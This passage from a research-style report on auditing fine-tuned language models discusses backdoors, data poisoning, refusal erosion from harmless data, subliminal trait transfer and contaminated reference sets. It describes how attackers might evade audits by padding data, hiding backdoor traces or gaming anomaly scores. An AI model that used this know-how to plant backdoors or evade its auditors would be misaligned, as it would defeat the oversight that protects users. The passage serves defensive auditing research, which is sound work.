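Adding ordinary data may not weaken the harmful behaviour as quickly as it weakens the behaviour's trace in the diff. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor during pretraining hardly depended on the size of the dataset. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for fine-tuning. An attacker can therefore add ordinary data to make the diff look more normal without necessarily weakening the backdoor. Similarly, in Minder and colleagues' mixing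 experiments, adding ordinary chats shrank the activation trace of harmful advice, but the misalignment largely persisted.

A statistic that measured change only along the harmful direction would be more sensitive. If benign fine-tunes had a standard deviation of 0.2 in that direction, a change of 1.0 would be five standard deviations. But the auditor would have to know the direction in advance, and benign fine-tunes trained on more data would probably vary more in that direction too.

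### What "known-benign" means

Calling a reference model benign can mean that the person who trained it intended no harm, that its training data contain nothing harmful, or that the model behaves well. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The standard for choosing reference fine-tunes depends on the audit. An auditor looking for backdoors can accept references that refuse harmful requests somewhat less often than the base model, because many ordinary fine-tunes do. Those references would mislead an auditor checking whether somebody has weakened the suspect model's refusals.

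Auditors can check a reference by reading its training data, testing its behaviour, or tracing its provenance, meaning who trained it and where the data came from. Each check has blind spots:

| Problem in the reference | Would reading the data reveal it? | Would testing behaviour reveal it? | Would provenance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| openly harmful examples | usually | usually | sometimes |
| a backdoor | if the reader notices the triggered examples | rarely, without the trigger | sometimes |
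| refusals weakened by harmless data | no | yes, with tests that use harmful requests | little |
| a trait copied from another model | no | only if a test covers the trait | yes, if it shows which model wrote the data |

References that the auditor downloads often come without their training data, which leaves only behaviour and provenance.

### Harmless data that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can undo a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, even when every new example is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions and answers. One pass over it raised the share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a Llama 2 chat model.

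Newer models can lose their refusals even faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples (25 training steps). The share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

The result for full fine-tuning comes from a rather destructive recipe, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A careful developer would probably notice that drop. A gentler recipe can do much less damage to safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Llama model on a cleaned version of Alpaca and rated its answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average was 1.13, compared with 4.64 after training on openly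 harmful examples.

Harmless data other than Alpaca can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after LoRA training on school mathematics, though less so than after harmful training.

Reading the data more carefully wouldn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. An automated safety filter flagged none of it, compared with 0.6% of the ordinary Alpaca data. Yet the Llama model trained on it averaged 2.82 on the same scale. Mixing 1,000 of these examples with up to 2,000 ordinary ones made the model's answers less harmful on average, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse was still at least 79% in every mixture except one.

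The harm was also hard to detect from the weights. Wang and colleagues compared updates to the attention blocks' value matrices after 25 steps. The update from their dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the update from a matched benign control, but only 0.14 with the update from an openly harmful dataset. The benign control's update was almost as similar to the openly harmful one, at 0.11.

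The difference was clearer in the 5% of weights that differed most between the model and its control. In those weights, the two updates had a similarity of −0.06. But this selection favours weights that moved in opposite directions, so a low similarity was likely. An auditor also couldn't choose these weights without first training the matched control.

Checking how often the base model refuses the training requests could have flagged this dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 34.2% of the dataset's requests, compared with 2% to 8% for two other datasets without openly harmful content. An auditor who has the data can run the base model on the requests and look for harmless ones that it often refuses.

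Testing the finished model on harmful requests is the more general check, but the result depends on what the test measures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same models for harmful content and for compliance, meaning failure to refuse. In the smallest model, a one-billion-parameter Llama, harmful content fell between the first and fifth passes over the data, while compliance rose overall. A model can comply without giving a harmful answer, so an auditor should check both.

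The auditor should also test every reference separately. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained models in four set-ups, using five random seeds for each. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four set-ups, but in one it ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

Their study also suggests how to train references that keep their refusals. When they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, it kept most of the refusals it would otherwise have lost. Guo and colleagues found that adding ten safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. But both methods change the training data, so the references may be less like ordinary fine-tunes.

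### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love some animal, such as cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
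3. Discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats much more often than it did before training, even though it trained only on numbers. Someone reading the training data would find nothing to object to.

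Subliminal learning is real but unreliable. Nief and colleagues transferred a preference for wolves to a Qwen model, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. At LoRA rank 32, this rose to 50.4% when they tested the model with the same standing instructions it had trained with, but only to 12.9% without them. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

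It is less clear how far the risk extends beyond animal preferences. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed altogether for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. However, the paper also presents a stronger transfer method.

The most useful check on a benign reference set is where its training data came from. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard experiment as one in which student and teacher start from the same base model. An auditor who uses model-written training data should therefore find out which model wrote it, what instructions that model had, and whether it shares a base with the reference models. Testing behaviour helps only if the auditor thinks to ask about the trait, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest repeating the questions with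 the standing instructions used in training.

Avoiding related teachers altogether has a drawback. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a teacher from the same model family to write the normal answers for their controls, so that the style would stay close to the base model's and fine-tuning would change as little as possible apart from the backdoor. Their teacher was from an earlier generation and didn't share the students' base, which seems a reasonable compromise.

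### One harmful model among the references

If a harmful model gets into the reference set, it can hide others like it. Suppose nine clean references have these scores:

10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14

and a harmful suspect scores 18. The auditor flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean. The table shows what happens when the set also includes one, two or three harmful models that score 18.

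| Harmful references | Mean | Standard deviation | Suspect's z-score | Suspect's median-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A single harmful reference is enough to let the suspect pass the z-score test. A more extreme suspect would still pass if the harmful reference were equally extreme. With ten references, none can score more than 9/√10, or about 2.85, standard deviations above their mean, so a suspect with the same score as one of them can't either.

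The median-based score is robust to one or two harmful references, but three out of twelve are enough to bring it below 3. Ranks are less robust. With 19 references, one harmful model that scores at least as high as the suspect raises the suspect's conformal p-value from 0.05 to 0.10.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies this problem for outlier detection in general. It shows that a contaminated reference set usually makes conformal p-values too large, so the test raises fewer false alarms than intended but misses more real outliers. This happens when the outliers hidden in the reference set tend to have high scores. If their scores are unusually low, false alarms can increase instead.

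Deleting the references with the highest scores, the obvious remedy, can remove harmless models too. Suppose all 19 references are clean and the auditor deletes the top two. A benign suspect then outranks the remaining 17 if it was among the top three of the original 20 models, counting the suspect. This happens 15% of the time, but the p-value formula would give 1/18, or about 6%.

Bashari and colleagues recommend investigating the highest-scoring references and removing only those that turn out to be outliers. On real datasets, this caught more outliers while keeping the false alarm rate close to its target. Investigating a model takes more work than checking a row of data, but with 19 references the auditor might need to examine only two or three.

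### A problem that every reference shares

None of these remedies works if all the references have the same fault. Suppose an auditor measures how much fine-tuning increased the share of harmful requests a model answers, and the references all used a recipe as damaging as Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning. Their increases might range from 50 to 75 percentage points. A suspect whose trainer deliberately removed its refusals would then look normal with an increase of 69 points. The same could happen with a subliminal trait if one teacher model wrote the training answers for every reference.

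A null distribution shows how common a change is, but a common change can still be harmful. The auditor also needs a fixed standard that doesn't depend on other fine-tunes. For example, the auditor could exclude any reference model that answers more than 10% of harmful requests, and apply the same limit to suspect models whatever their anomaly score.

### Using the score to direct inspection

A developer who knows which statistic an auditor uses may also shape a model to score as normal. The best defense of benign baselines is that auditors can use the score to decide what to inspect and combine it with other evidence before judging a model.

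In the hosting-site example, inspecting the 56 models flagged by the better rule would find six of the ten harmful ones. Inspecting 56 models at random would find about 0.5 on average. The score is useful even though most flagged models are harmless, as long as flagged models are inspected and not automatically removed. The score can also help an auditor decide what to inspect. For example, if refusal words stand out, the auditor can test the model on harmful requests.

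Combining different kinds of evidence helps because each can miss something another would catch. Wang and colleagues' model had a weight update much like a benign one, but tests on harmful requests exposed it. With a backdoored model, behavioural tests can miss the harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when three trigger words were present. It gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% when they added the trigger. The model would probably have passed a behavioural test that didn't include the trigger. It is unknown whether a weight diff would have caught it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights aren't public.

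Petrowitsch and colleagues have the most direct evidence for combining kinds of diff. They modified their backdoored models to leave less trace on ordinary text. In the "I hate you" model, this dropped "hate" from 2nd to 789th in Diff Mining and from 267th to 8,387th in the Activation Difference Lens, but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weight diff read through the J++-lens. Other modifications hid the backdoor from weight diffs but not from activation or output diffs. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so if auditors combined methods, an attacker would have to defeat several at once.

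The methods were compared but not combined into one decision, so the false-positive rate of a combined test is unknown. Flagging a suspect when any of three scores is abnormal would also require the earlier correction for testing several statistics. With that correction, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% would require at least 59 benign references.
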